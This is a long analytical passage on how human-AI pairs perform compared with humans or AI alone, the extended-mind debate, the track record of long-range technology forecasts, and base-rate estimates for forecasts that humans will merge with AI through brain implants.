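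Human-computer pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two, person or computer, did better alone (g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Compared with that stronger partner, pairs did worse when the task was to choose between set options (−0.27). They seemed to do better when the task was to create something, such as a text or an image (0.19), but only 34 comparisons covered such tasks and the gain could be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

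The result depended even more on whether the person or the AI was better at the task alone. Where people were better, the pair beat both (0.46), and where the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two of the three tasks in a study that used the same design for each. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent, the AI 73 and the pair 69. At identifying birds, people scored 81 percent, the AI 73 and the pair 90. The person made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the systems reviewed. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it can't.

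If that is right, better AI should make synergy rarer wherever people keep the final say. Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI alone, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. The new review covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. People still did better with AI than without it (0.53), and human-AI pairs still did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.35).

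The second figure is much less certain than the first, because only 171 of the comparisons, from 54 experiments, included the AI working alone. Removing eight unusual experiments shrinks the loss to −0.20. The researchers themselves checked only small samples of the agents' work. A second AI from a different company found no wrong numbers in the 30 papers it rechecked.

In the new review by Vaccaro and colleagues, human-AI pairs did relatively well when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, as Licklider had proposed. This suggests that dividing the work helps, but the researchers tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the others in other ways.

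### Doctors with and without AI

Medicine has some of the clearest comparisons, because researchers can give doctors and AI the same written cases.

| Study | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Everett and colleagues, 2025 | 75% | 87% or 90% | 82% to 85% |
| Chanda and colleagues, 2026 | 70.8% | 87.5% | 82.6% |
| Microsoft, 2026 (complex cases) | 36% | 83% | Not tested |

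(The studies used different cases and scoring, so the figures are comparable only within a row.)

The 2024 trial summarised in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) found that giving doctors the AI model GPT-4 hardly helped them, though the model scored far higher by itself. One explanation was that the doctors didn't know how to use it. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tried to fix this with a version of GPT-4 set up to collaborate. The doctor and the AI each assessed the case, and the AI then compared the two assessments, pointed out disagreements and criticised both. Of the seventy doctors who took part, those who saw the AI's opinion before forming their own averaged 85 percent, and those who saw it afterwards averaged 82 percent.

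That was a real improvement on 75 percent, so design matters. But the AI alone still had the highest average, which the paper gives as 90 percent in one place and 87 in another. The difference between the AI and the teams was not statistically significant, and the AI's figure rests on only 30 answers, so this trial doesn't show which was better and provides no evidence of synergy. Unexpectedly, when the AI received a doctor's answer along with the case, its supposedly independent analysis seemed to drift towards that answer.

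*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports on 46 doctors who each answered 16 questions about skin conditions, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. The paper doesn't give the AI's accuracy on these 736 decisions, but it can be calculated from other counts. The AI was right on 171 of the 215 decisions that the doctors first got wrong, and wrong on 48 of the 521 that they first got right. It was therefore right 644 times, or 87.5 percent, and the doctors would have done better on average by always copying it.

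The doctors and the AI could still have done better together. The doctor, the AI or both had the right answer in 692 cases, so a doctor who always knew which answer to trust would have scored 94 percent. The doctors got 84 fewer right, because they failed to adopt a correct answer from the AI in 61 cases and abandoned a correct answer of their own in 23. They therefore lost more by trusting the AI too little than by trusting it too much, although the paper's title emphasises false reliance.

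The doctors couldn't have fixed this just by trusting the AI more. When the AI was wrong but a doctor thought one of its sources supported its answer, the doctor gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. When no source seemed to support the wrong answer, doctors gave up a correct one in only 2 of 25 cases.

In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), doctors with the model and an internet search were 21 percentage points more accurate than doctors with the search alone. This is strong evidence that the model helped the doctors, but the comparison can't show whether doctors using the model did better than the model would have alone.

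In a Microsoft study of October 2026, an AI system worked through 304 difficult published cases, asking for information and ordering tests. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), it found the expected diagnosis in 83 percent of them, compared with 36 percent for doctors with reference materials and 22 percent for doctors without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and doctors scored 47 percent. The study compared the system with individual doctors, not with specialist teams. It reported no results for doctors working with the system, so it isn't evidence for or against partnership.

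Synergy does occur outside medicine. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) compared three ways of deciding how much stock to order: people with suggestions from a standard mathematical method, a language model with the same method, and people who made the final decision after seeing the model's proposal. The third scored about 10 percent higher than the better of the other two, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The average loss found in the reviews is therefore not inevitable, even when a person makes the final decision.

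### What the experiments leave out

These experiments are short. Everett's doctors each completed about four cases in one hour-long session. People who use an assistant every day for years may learn where it goes wrong, which would make the pair better than any of these results suggest. They may also lose the skills they need to catch its mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues state that their estimates don't establish how learning, skills or organisations' performance change over time.

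The researchers in these experiments also choose the question in advance, whereas Licklider expected the person to choose the goal and form the hypothesis with the computer's help. In a diagnostic trial, the doctor only has to pick an answer, which the AI often does better. The 2024 review also excluded tasks that people and AI can only do together, because there would be no solo score to compare. The figures therefore don't capture cases such as a scientist finding a better question after a week of talking to an AI system.

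For well-defined tasks, studies fairly consistently find that people do better with AI than without it, but that where the AI is better than the person, the two together often do worse than the AI alone. This is roughly what we would expect at the end of the interval Licklider predicted, in which people and computers would achieve the most by working together. Some tasks are reaching that point long before others.

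### Has the merger already happened?

A different argument makes the performance of the pair irrelevant. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a device outside the body can be part of a person's mind. They imagined Inga, who hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to remember. He looks up the address in his notebook and goes there too. The argument runs as follows:

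1. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Her memory counts as a belief because of what it does: it is available when she needs it and guides where she goes.
2. The entry in Otto's notebook does the same for him.
3. If something would count as part of thinking when it happened inside the head, its being outside is no reason to exclude it.
4. So Otto also believed it before he looked, and the notebook is part of his mind.

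Clark and Chalmers counted Otto's notebook as part of his mind because he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts it automatically. He also accepted each entry when he wrote it, though they weren't sure this condition was necessary. They didn't mean that every object a person uses becomes part of the mind.

Clark and Chalmers also discussed the video game Tetris, in which players can rotate a falling block in their heads in about a second or press a button to rotate it on the screen in about a third of that time. They imagined a player whose brain implant rotated the block as fast as the computer did. If using the implant is thinking, they argued, using the button should be too. On this view, a tool can be part of someone's thinking without being surgically implanted. In *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003), Clark concluded that people have long been cyborgs, because human brains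 are unusually good at making tools part of how they think. He pointed out that someone wearing a watch will say they know the time before looking at it.

The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa replied that this confuses being connected to a mind with being part of one. Otto's notebook affects his thinking, but so do many things that nobody would call part of him. They also argued that marks on paper, unlike thoughts, mean something only because people interpret them. Clark answered that the argument depends on what the notebook does for Otto, not just on its connection to him.

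Robert Rupert questioned whether Otto's notebook does the same job as biological memory. People remember words better if they came up with them themselves, and old associations interfere with new ones. Notebooks show neither effect. A psychologist who counted notebooks as memory would have to give up much of what the field has discovered about remembering. Rupert thought it simpler to say that the mind is in the head and makes heavy use of tools. His position seems stronger for psychology, while Clark and Chalmers have a better case if the aim is to explain why Otto went to 53rd Street. Both sides agree on what Otto can do, so measuring his performance won't settle the dispute.

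An AI assistant fits the argument less well than a notebook does, and the contact list on a phone fits it much better than an assistant. Kim Sterelny objected that people have to guard against outside information because others can tamper with it, while they needn't be as wary of their own memories. The doctors in the study by Chanda and colleagues showed this caution when they inspected the AI's sources and rejected some of its answers, as people do with a colleague. They also hadn't accepted those answers earlier, as Otto had accepted his notes. A user who trusted an assistant automatically would come closer to meeting the conditions, but would also adopt all of its mistakes.

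If Clark and Chalmers are right, people merged with their technology when they began to rely on written notes, thousands of years before computers. Someone who forecast in 1960 that humans would merge with technology by 2026 would have been right, but so would someone who said 1961. Both would have been right even if nobody had ever built another computer. Forecasters should therefore give every such forecast a probability of 100 percent, and they would all receive a perfect Brier score of zero, so the scores can't distinguish good forecasters from bad ones.

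If the claim is limited to electronic devices, Altman's 2017 suggestion that the merge had begun with phones could be true, but a phone that stores addresses meets the conditions without any AI. Kurzweil and Musk forecast that people would gain new abilities from devices in their brains. Otto's notebook restores part of an ability that Inga never lost, so even if it is part of his mind, it doesn't fulfill their forecasts.

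## Studies of how long-range technology forecasts turn out

About 45 percent of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts for 2000 came true, and volunteers rated Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 more true than false in 24 percent of their assessments. Finding out whether people who forecast a merger with machines do worse than other forecasters requires comparing these figures with results for forecasts about weapons, spacecraft and other technologies. Researchers have scored several collections of such forecasts and found hit rates from 14 to 76 percent. Much of that spread comes from how they chose and judged the forecasts.

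### Hit rates from 14 to 76 percent

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way. Specialists predicted their own technology no better than other people did, and general technical expertise helped only weakly, if at all. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. This counts against forecasts such as Warwick's that people with implants will leave everyone else behind as a subspecies.

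In 2022 the research firm Arb scored nonfiction predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, writes that he chose them because they were famous for their stories, not for accurate predictions. Arb searched 475 files, about a third of their nonfiction, and hired contractors to help with the scoring. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, concluded that the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

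The lowest and highest rates both come from studies of published technology forecasts. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, report that Fye and colleagues found a success rate of 38 to 39 percent for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14 percent for longer ones. Kott and Perconti, who worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, found a far higher rate for military technology. They took 81 statements about 2020 from works written in the 1990s, including a magazine article and a war novel. Ten senior army technologists scored the statements from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76.

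Kott and Perconti also cite a small study by Parente and Anderson-Parente. In 1981, forecasters said whether each of 18 developments in mental health care would occur within thirty years, and they were right about 13.

| Study | Forecasts | Years ahead | Test | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | Varied | Fulfilled or being fulfilled | Under 50% |
| Leech | 52 by Asimov | 30 or more | Arb's scorers; unclear cases left out | 44% |
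| Leech | 277 by Clarke | 30 or more | Same | 47% |
| Leech | 60 by Heinlein | 30 or more | Same | 32% |
| Fye and colleagues | Published technology forecasts | 11 or more | Happened close to the forecast year | 14% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 on military technology | 20–30 | A working system existed somewhere | 76% |
| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 18 on mental health care | 30 | Occurred or not | 72% |

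### Why the rates differ so much

Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as correct only if the event came within 30 percent of the forecast time. Something expected in ten years had to arrive between the seventh year and the thirteenth. Under this rule, RAND's automation panel, which expected a brain-computer link in 46 years, would have failed when none arrived by about 2024. The science panel expected it in 56 years and would have until about 2037. Because the rule allows a larger error on longer forecasts, a stricter deadline can't explain the fall to 14 percent. Of the nine features of a forecast that Fye's team examined, only the time horizon and the method significantly affected accuracy, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech forecasting retrospective analysis and what it says about predicting technology* (2026). Quantitative methods did better than qualitative ones.

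Kott and Perconti used a much easier test. A forecast passed if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had a tested system, a company was selling one, or somebody was using one, even experimentally. This was reasonable because armies often wait for a war before they put a new weapon into service. But forecasts of merging with technology would pass very easily. Kahn and Wiener's forecast of practical electronic communication with the brain would pass, for example, because a few experimental patients had sent messages through an implant by 2000.

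Kott and Perconti also applied a looser test, under which a forecast passed if it pointed to a line of research that had advanced and was still active. Of the 81 statements, 72 passed, or 89 percent. Most of the failed forecasts about brain implants would pass too, since research on implants is thriving. In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), they described the accuracy of military technology forecasts as "76% or better", but on a stricter reading of their data, only 59 of the 81 statements, or 73 percent, scored above one-half.

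Vague wording can raise or lower a hit rate, depending on how researchers handle it. Kott and Perconti left out statements such as "growing role of information", some of which a lenient judge would probably have counted as correct. They also made the test harder by turning cautious statements into firm ones, changing "technology X might be available if the research succeeds" to "technology X will be available". Arb's percentages leave out unclear cases and near misses. Counting those as failures would lower Asimov's hit rate from 44 percent to 35, Clarke's from 47 to 40 and Heinlein's from 32 to 28.

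A forecast's score also depends on who judges it. Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, had an AI model find and score Asimov's predictions in a newspaper article. Ten of the predictions it found matched ones on Arb's list, and the model gave seven of them the same score as Arb had. This overstates how well the model and Arb agree, because Spicer had adjusted the instructions to bring the model's scores closer to Arb's. Kott and Perconti's judges all worked for the US Army, and may have been more willing than outsiders to accept that a military system worked.

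### Easy questions

A high hit rate can also come from questions that almost anyone would get right. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. In 1988, 13 people estimated the probability that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers. In 1997, 34 people did the same and also estimated the probability of changes to national borders.

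The nuclear specialists gave the actual outcome a probability above 50 percent in 96 percent of their forecasts, but always saying "no" would have been right 92 percent of the time, because the event happened in only about 8 percent of the cases. The non-specialists were right 94.3 percent of the time, compared with 93.8 percent for always saying "no".

Forecasts that a country probably *would* declare itself a nuclear power are more informative. Specialists were right in 51 of 66 of these (77 percent) and non-specialists in 46 of 83 (55 percent). This is evidence that expertise can help over long periods, though it didn't help with borders, where specialists had an average Brier score of 0.097 and non-specialists 0.092 (lower is better). Tetlock and colleagues admit that they asked easy questions about a placid period of history.

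The same caution applies to sceptics about merging. A sceptic who predicts each year that no healthy person will buy a memory implant within twelve months can have a perfect record without any knowledge of neuroscience.

Arb tried to account for easy predictions by rating each one's difficulty from 1 to 5. Among those rated 4 or 5, Asimov got 10 of 21 right, Clarke 14 of 24 and Heinlein 1 of 17. Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov, who predicted in 1964 that people would read documents and passages from books on a phone screen. He thought many of Clarke's hits were less impressive because they amounted to predicting that progress would be unexciting. Some of Heinlein's hits were obvious, such as that there would be no time travel.

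Karnofsky had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity, and wanted to know whether a poor forecasting record undermined that view. He concluded that it didn't, because even if forecasts about AI were no better than Asimov's, a chance of about one-half would be enough to take them seriously. This is a sound argument for preparing for an event, but it gives little support to any particular date. He also concedes that there is no clear numerical standard for a "fine" hit rate.

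Muehlhauser was more pessimistic about much of the same literature, concluding that it was difficult to learn anything of value from it. Researchers seldom had a simple method to compare the forecasters with, such as a poll of educated people or a straight-line projection. The organisers of even the most prominent exercises apparently never checked the results, so the forecasters had little reason to strive for accuracy. Even precise forecasts could be hard to check. One forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would have passed a million people by 2000, but it was not entirely clear what counted as a city, and the two sources that researchers found gave figures for some years but not for 2000.

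Muehlhauser's objections are a good reason not to rank forecasters who differ by a few percentage points, but a weaker reason to ignore the hit rates altogether, because those rates don't justify 90 percent confidence in a bold forecast for thirty years ahead. Newer exercises should be easier to learn from because they collect probabilities. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) had specialists and experienced general forecasters debate threats to humanity for four months. Neither group changed the other's views much, and it will take decades to find out which was right about the long-run threats.

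### How the choice of forecasts changes a hit rate

Most arguments about long-range forecasting rest on a few famous examples. Suppose that 40 of 100 predictions come true. An admirer remembers half of the hits and a tenth of the misses, and a critic remembers the reverse.

| Collection | Hits | Misses | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All predictions | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Admirer's famous successes | 20 | 6 | 77% |
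| Critic's famous failures | 4 | 30 | 12% |

The size of the distortion depends on how much more likely people are to remember one kind of prediction than the other. In this example, 40 percent of the predictions were hits. The admirer is five times as likely to remember a hit as a miss, so he recalls 200 hits for every 60 misses, a hit rate of 77 percent. The critic has the opposite bias and recalls 40 hits for every 300 misses, or 12 percent. Each collection is accurate as far as it goes, but their hit rates differ by 65 percentage points.

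In 2014, journalists celebrated a 1964 article by Isaac Asimov that predicted what the world would be like fifty years later. Arb scored a larger sample of predictions from his nonfiction and found a hit rate of 44 percent.

Famous forecasts of merging probably fail more often than ordinary ones. Newspapers reported Winter's forecast of a chip that would record a whole life because the idea was startling, and the forecast failed. A forecast that more deaf people would get cochlear implants would not have made headlines. The fairest evidence therefore comes from complete lists, such as Kahn and Wiener's hundred forecasts or all the forecasts in a chapter by Kurzweil, though someone still chose which lists to score.

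### Predictions of human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Ninety-five of them gave a date for human-level AI, which Armstrong reduced to a single year. Fifteen had already failed by 2012, all because human-level AI did not yet exist, so they don't provide a useful hit rate. The rest were still open, and rapid progress in AI since then has made many of them look more reasonable.

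The paper is more useful on how people choose dates. About a third of the predictions (34 of 95) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. One explanation is that such a date is near enough to make the forecaster's work seem important but too distant to embarrass the forecaster soon. Musk's 2024 forecast of hundreds of millions of Neuralink users within 20 years falls in the same range. The pattern doesn't prove that any one forecast is wrong, since an honest estimate can also be 20 years.

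Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts', but this finding came from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their data had no column showing who was an expert. They had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of on a model or an argument, so Kurzweil and Moravec each appeared in both groups. Sotala confirmed the error in a 2016 post.

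Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them. Of those by people working on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans across most tasks), 54 percent put it 10 to 25 years away, compared with 47 percent for futurists, 27 percent for other AI researchers and 13 percent for everyone else. The samples are small, but the pattern would make sense if people who expect a technology soon are more likely to work on it. The same may be true of brain emulation, where specialists are more hopeful than neuroscientists in general.

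### Do forecasters expect to be saved just in time?

The "Maes-Garreau law" is the claim that people predict that a technology they long for will arrive in the last years they could still be alive to benefit from it. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, proposed it in 2007 and named it after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. If it were true, we could learn little from forecasts of mind uploading except when the forecasters expected to die.

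Armstrong and Sotala tested the Maes-Garreau law on 55 predictions of human-level AI for which they could estimate how long the forecaster would live. Only 12 (22 percent) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, before or after. If the dates were spread evenly over the range their graph covers, thirty years on either side, about 17 percent would fall that close by chance. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* describes another check on a later version of the data. Under the law, older people should expect AI much sooner than younger people, but the correlation between age and predicted waiting time was −0.017, practically zero.

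The Maes-Garreau law could still hold for predictions of mind uploading, which it was originally based on. Maes reportedly plotted the dates that people had publicly predicted for uploading against the years they would turn seventy and found that the two matched, but nobody kept the data. AI Impacts points out that wishful thinking should be stronger for uploading than for human-level AI, because uploading might save the forecaster from death, which human-level AI would not do directly.

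The 2024 survey of neuroscientists did not show this pattern. Their median date for a human emulation was 2125, when practically all of them will be dead. But they were answering a questionnaire, whereas Maes looked at people who had chosen to make a public prediction. Someone who expects uploading in 2125 has less reason to announce it, so Maes's pattern could partly reflect who chooses to make predictions. On this evidence, the law is false for human-level AI and unproven for uploading, and a forecaster's age is a poor reason to dismiss the date they predict.

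### Which rates apply to forecasts of merging

Forecasts of enhancement implants and copied brains seem to have done worse than long-range forecasts in general. The dates of six prominent ones have passed, and all six missed: RAND's two median dates for a brain-computer link, Kurzweil's computers in people's bodies, Winter's chip, Markram's artificial brain and Itskov's brain transplant. If each had independently had a 40 percent chance of coming true, the probability of six misses would have been 0.6⁶, or about 5 percent. But the six were not independent, since several depended on brains being easier to read or copy than they were, and some became well known because they were extreme. Forecasts of restorative implants did much better. Kahn and Wiener's forecasts of replacement organs and limbs and Kurzweil's of cochlear and retinal implants were not daring, but all came true.

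A 30 to 45 percent chance seems a reasonable starting estimate for a forecast that a new technology will exist within 30 to 50 years. Wise's result and Arb's scores for the three writers support this estimate, as does Albright's finding that fewer than about half of the 1967 forecasts outside computing came true. These studies covered many predictions over several decades, and people other than the forecasters did the scoring. The estimate should be lower for a forecast that most people will use the technology or that it will change society, because Wise found such effects harder to predict.

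Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as correct only if the event arrived near its predicted date, so their 14 percent success rate is a closer comparison for forecasts that name a particular year. It is too low for forecasts that something will happen "by" a year, because those can also come true early.

Kott and Perconti's 76 percent figure applies only to whether a working example of a technology will exist somewhere. Even on that question, statements about weapons, vehicles and other physical systems averaged 65 percent, compared with 87 percent for sensors, networks and other information technology. None of the 81 statements involved surgery, and the closest to a merger of human and machine was an armoured exoskeleton, which a soldier can take off.

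## How to calibrate current forecasts that humans and AI will merge

Sam Altman and Elon Musk both expect people to merge with AI, and each has co-founded a company to bring it about. Ray Kurzweil expects it by 2045. Nobody can score these forecasts yet, but once it is clear what each one predicts, the record of earlier forecasts can help estimate its probability.

### What the forecasters now expect

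In his 2017 essay, Altman repeated other people's guesses that the merge would happen between 2025 and 2075, and added that it would probably come sooner than most people think. He was more certain about the technologies, writing that superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces were all going to happen unless humanity destroyed itself first. He gave no date for any of them and didn't say which would complete the merge, so the forecast can't be scored.

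Altman came closer to a checkable forecast in June 2025. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he suggested that by 2035 the world might go from a breakthrough in materials one year to "true high-bandwidth brain-computer interfaces" the next. He thought at least some people would probably decide to "plug in".

*Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in July 2026 both Altman and Musk said the singularity had arrived. Their claim is about AI overtaking people, which could happen without anyone merging with it. Quiroz-Gutierrez also points out that if the change is as gradual as Altman describes, any new AI ability could be treated as another sign of it. It is hard to think of an observation that would count against such a claim.

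Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded in a personal capacity, announced $252 million of funding in January 2026. According to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*, the company is starting with proteins that would make neural activity easier to detect and an ultrasound device outside the brain tissue that would pick it up. Electrodes reach a few millimetres into the brain and record only nearby neurons, whereas ultrasound can penetrate many centimetres and show details about a tenth of a millimetre across. The company hasn't said how it would get the proteins into the brain, but gene therapy is the likely route.

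Merge Labs has set no date. Alex Blania, another co-founder, told Core Memory that the work would "probably take many years". The company aims to make a device that as many people as possible can use, including the founders. An early version might rest on the membrane around the brain, which would make it an implant, and a later one might sit outside the head. A forecaster should decide in advance whether the later version would count as an enhancement implant. It seems fair to count it if the user must first have a permanent treatment to alter their neurons.

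Musk's near-term aims for Neuralink are mostly restorative. *Elon Musk says Neuralink's brain implants could help people with paralysis* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that in October 2026 he described implants for paralysis and blindness, and hoped that later ones would help people walk and use their hands again. In June he had reportedly said that Neuralink could one day give people "superhuman cybernetic abilities" (*Musk claims Neuralink could give humans superhuman abilities*, The News International, 2026). Neuralink's president, DJ Seo, was more definite in 2025, saying that someone "otherwise healthy" would get one of its implants in about three to four years. *Elon Musk Calls Neuralink 'Jesus-Level Technology'* (IBTimes UK) gives the target as 2030.

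Musk also said in August 2024 that an implant might carry a megabit (a million bits) per second in five years (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Elon Musk*). Neuralink's best users score around 10 bits per second in cursor tests. The rate would have to double about 17 times by August 2029, or once every two months. In the same interview, Musk was "pretty confident" that within a year or two someone with an implant would outperform a professional video-game player (Fortune, 2024). Neuralink had not announced such a win by August 2026, when the two years ended, so that forecast missed.

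In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil expects microscopic robots in the brain's blood vessels to connect people's minds to the cloud during the 2030s. He dates the full merger to 2045, by which time he expects intelligence to "expand a millionfold" (Buntz, 2025, *Altman's rumored brain interface startup chases thought-to-ChatGPT dreams*).

| Forecast | Which claim it makes | What would make it true | Due |
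|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2017: humans and machines merge | Any of the four | Undefined | 2025–2075 |
| Altman, 2025: high-bandwidth interfaces, and some people "plug in" | Enhancement implant | Healthy people using an interface much faster than today's | 2035 |
| Merge Labs, 2026: an interface for as many people as possible | Enhancement implant | Healthy customers in large numbers | None |
| Seo, 2025: an implant in a healthy person | Enhancement implant, if it adds an ability | One operation | 2028–2030 |
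| Musk, 2024: a megabit per second | Enhancement implant, if the user is healthy | One user's measured rate | August 2029 |
| Musk, 2024: hundreds of millions of users | Enhancement implant | At least 200 million people with Neuralink's implants | 2044 |
| Kurzweil, 2024: brains connected to the cloud | Enhancement implant | One healthy person with a working link, on the most lenient reading | End of 2039 |
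| Kurzweil: full merger | Enhancement implant, perhaps uploading | No agreed measure | 2045 |

Nearly all of these forecasts are about enhancement implants. Only Kurzweil's last one might require copying a brain, so the late dates the neuroscientists gave for emulating a human brain are not evidence against the others.

Journalists can make current implants sound closer to these forecasts than they are. Vance wrote that while other people use chat windows, Noland Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain". Arbaugh's implant lets him move a cursor, and he uses AI through a screen, as everyone else does.

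### A million healthy users by 2036

Even an otherwise clear forecast about enhancement implants needs to include how many people will use them before anyone can give it a probability. People who write about merging tend to assume that humanity will do what a few people do, which Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026) calls "the assumption of scale".

One version of the forecast is that at least a million living people will have enhancement implants by 5 December 2036. Counts published by health regulators would show whether it came true. A million is about one person in 8,000, and not many more than the number of cochlear implants that surgeons had fitted by 2019, so it is a low threshold for a change in the human condition.

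One way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened is to use the length of time it has failed to happen. The method is a form of Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician:

1. Assume that the event has the same chance, p, in every year. Start with no opinion about p, treating all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely.
2. A run of t years without the event has probability (1 − p)ᵗ. Weight each value of p by that amount, which makes high values implausible after a long wait.
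3. Average over the weighted values. The chance of n more years without the event comes to (t + 1)/(t + n + 1), so the chance that it happens within n years is n/(t + n + 1).

In 1964, 62 years ago, RAND's panels forecast a brain-computer link for extending intelligence. Counting from then, the chance of success within the next ten years is 10/(62 + 10 + 1), or 14 percent. If AI produces twenty years' progress in those ten, the chance is 20/(62 + 20 + 1), or 24 percent.

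| Count from | Years without success | Ten years at the usual pace | Twenty years' progress in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964: RAND panels forecast the link | 62 | 14% | 24% |
| 1998: first long-term implant for decoding brain signals | 28 | 26% | 41% |
| 2016: Musk founds Neuralink | 10 | 48% | 65% |

The start date matters this much because the formula uses no other information. It starts with a high probability that the event will happen very soon, and a short wait lowers that probability only a little. Counting from 2016 more than triples the estimate, although founding a company that year did not make brains easier to enhance.

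Both of the earlier dates are defensible. The case for 1998 is that nobody could have sold an enhancement implant in 1970, so the years before anyone could decode signals from a patient's brain hardly count as failed attempts. The case for 1964 is that people were already forecasting the link then, and leaving out the years before progress became visible makes the forecast look better than it should. The 1998 implant was also restorative, so someone could extend the argument for 1998 to say that serious attempts at enhancement have not begun, and set t to zero. The formula would then give an absurd 91 percent chance of success by 2036.

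The formula's first step, which assumes no opinion about p, is unreasonable. A person who started that way in 1964 would have been 91 percent confident that there would be a million enhanced people by 1974. Forecasters can start from a more sensible opinion by replacing the 1 in n/(t + n + 1) with the number of years within which they would originally have given the event an even chance. RAND's automation panel put the link 46 years away, which makes the estimate 10/(62 + 10 + 46), or 8 percent. Starting with the same opinion in 1998 would make it 10/84, or 12 percent, so the choice of start date changes the estimate by 4 percentage points instead of 12.

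Even 8 percent is probably too high, because the panel was predicting when the first such link would exist, not when a million people would have one. The formula also assumes that every year has the same chance, but users have to accumulate over time. Counting from 1964, it gives a 1.6 percent chance of reaching a million users in 2027 alone, although healthy people can't yet buy such an implant. Suppose that 1,000 healthy people received enhancement implants in 2030, far more than Seo's target of one, and that the yearly number doubled after that. The total by the end of 2036 would be 127,000. To pass a million by then, the yearly number would have to triple every year.

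Use of older devices grew far more slowly. NeuroPace took 20 years to develop its epilepsy implant and win approval, and then expected only 500 operations in a year, according to Columbia Engineering's *Brains and machines*. At that rate, a million operations would take 2,000 years.

The table's last assumption, that AI doubles the pace, applies to the whole process, not just the research. Suppose that half the time needed to develop an implant goes on research and half on waiting for trials and regulators. If AI makes the research five times faster, ten years' work takes six years, and a decade brings about 17 years' progress. If the research took no time, the waiting would still take five years, and a decade would bring 20 years' progress. The doubling in the right-hand column therefore requires either that research takes no time or that trials become quicker too.

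### One healthy volunteer

Seo's target is much easier to meet, and Neuralink's record gives some idea of when that might happen. The company took 3.1 times as long as planned to reach its first patient. Applying that ratio to Seo's three to four years gives 9.3 to 12.4 years, so a healthy person would receive the implant between about 2034 and 2037. If the target is 2030, five years after he spoke, the same ratio gives about 2040.

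The low end of the adjustment comes from the vision implants, whose ratio has reached 1.4. That ratio would put Seo's healthy volunteer between 2029 and 2031, but this is a minimum because the implants haven't arrived and the ratio is still rising.

Taipei Times (2022) reported that, according to current and former employees, Neuralink repeatedly missed its internal deadlines for getting permission to start human trials. Its managers seem to have misjudged how long the work would take, rather than just announcing dates they didn't believe.

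Implanting a single healthy volunteer would fulfil Seo's forecast, even if the implant did nothing that a computer mouse couldn't. Philip Kennedy's operation in Belize shows that a determined healthy person can find a surgeon, and Neuralink could also choose a country with looser rules. But a death or serious injury in a healthy volunteer could set back its medical trials, so the company has good reason to wait. The chance of such an operation seems to be about 10 percent by the end of 2030 and 40 percent by the end of 2036.

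### Why AI might break the pattern

All these estimates assume that the next decade will resemble past ones, but Altman expects it not to. He argued in *The Gentle Singularity* that if AI let researchers do a decade's work in a year, or a month, the rate of progress would be quite different. Clark (2026) went further in *Import AI 458*, saying that AI able to develop its own successor could arrive within two years.

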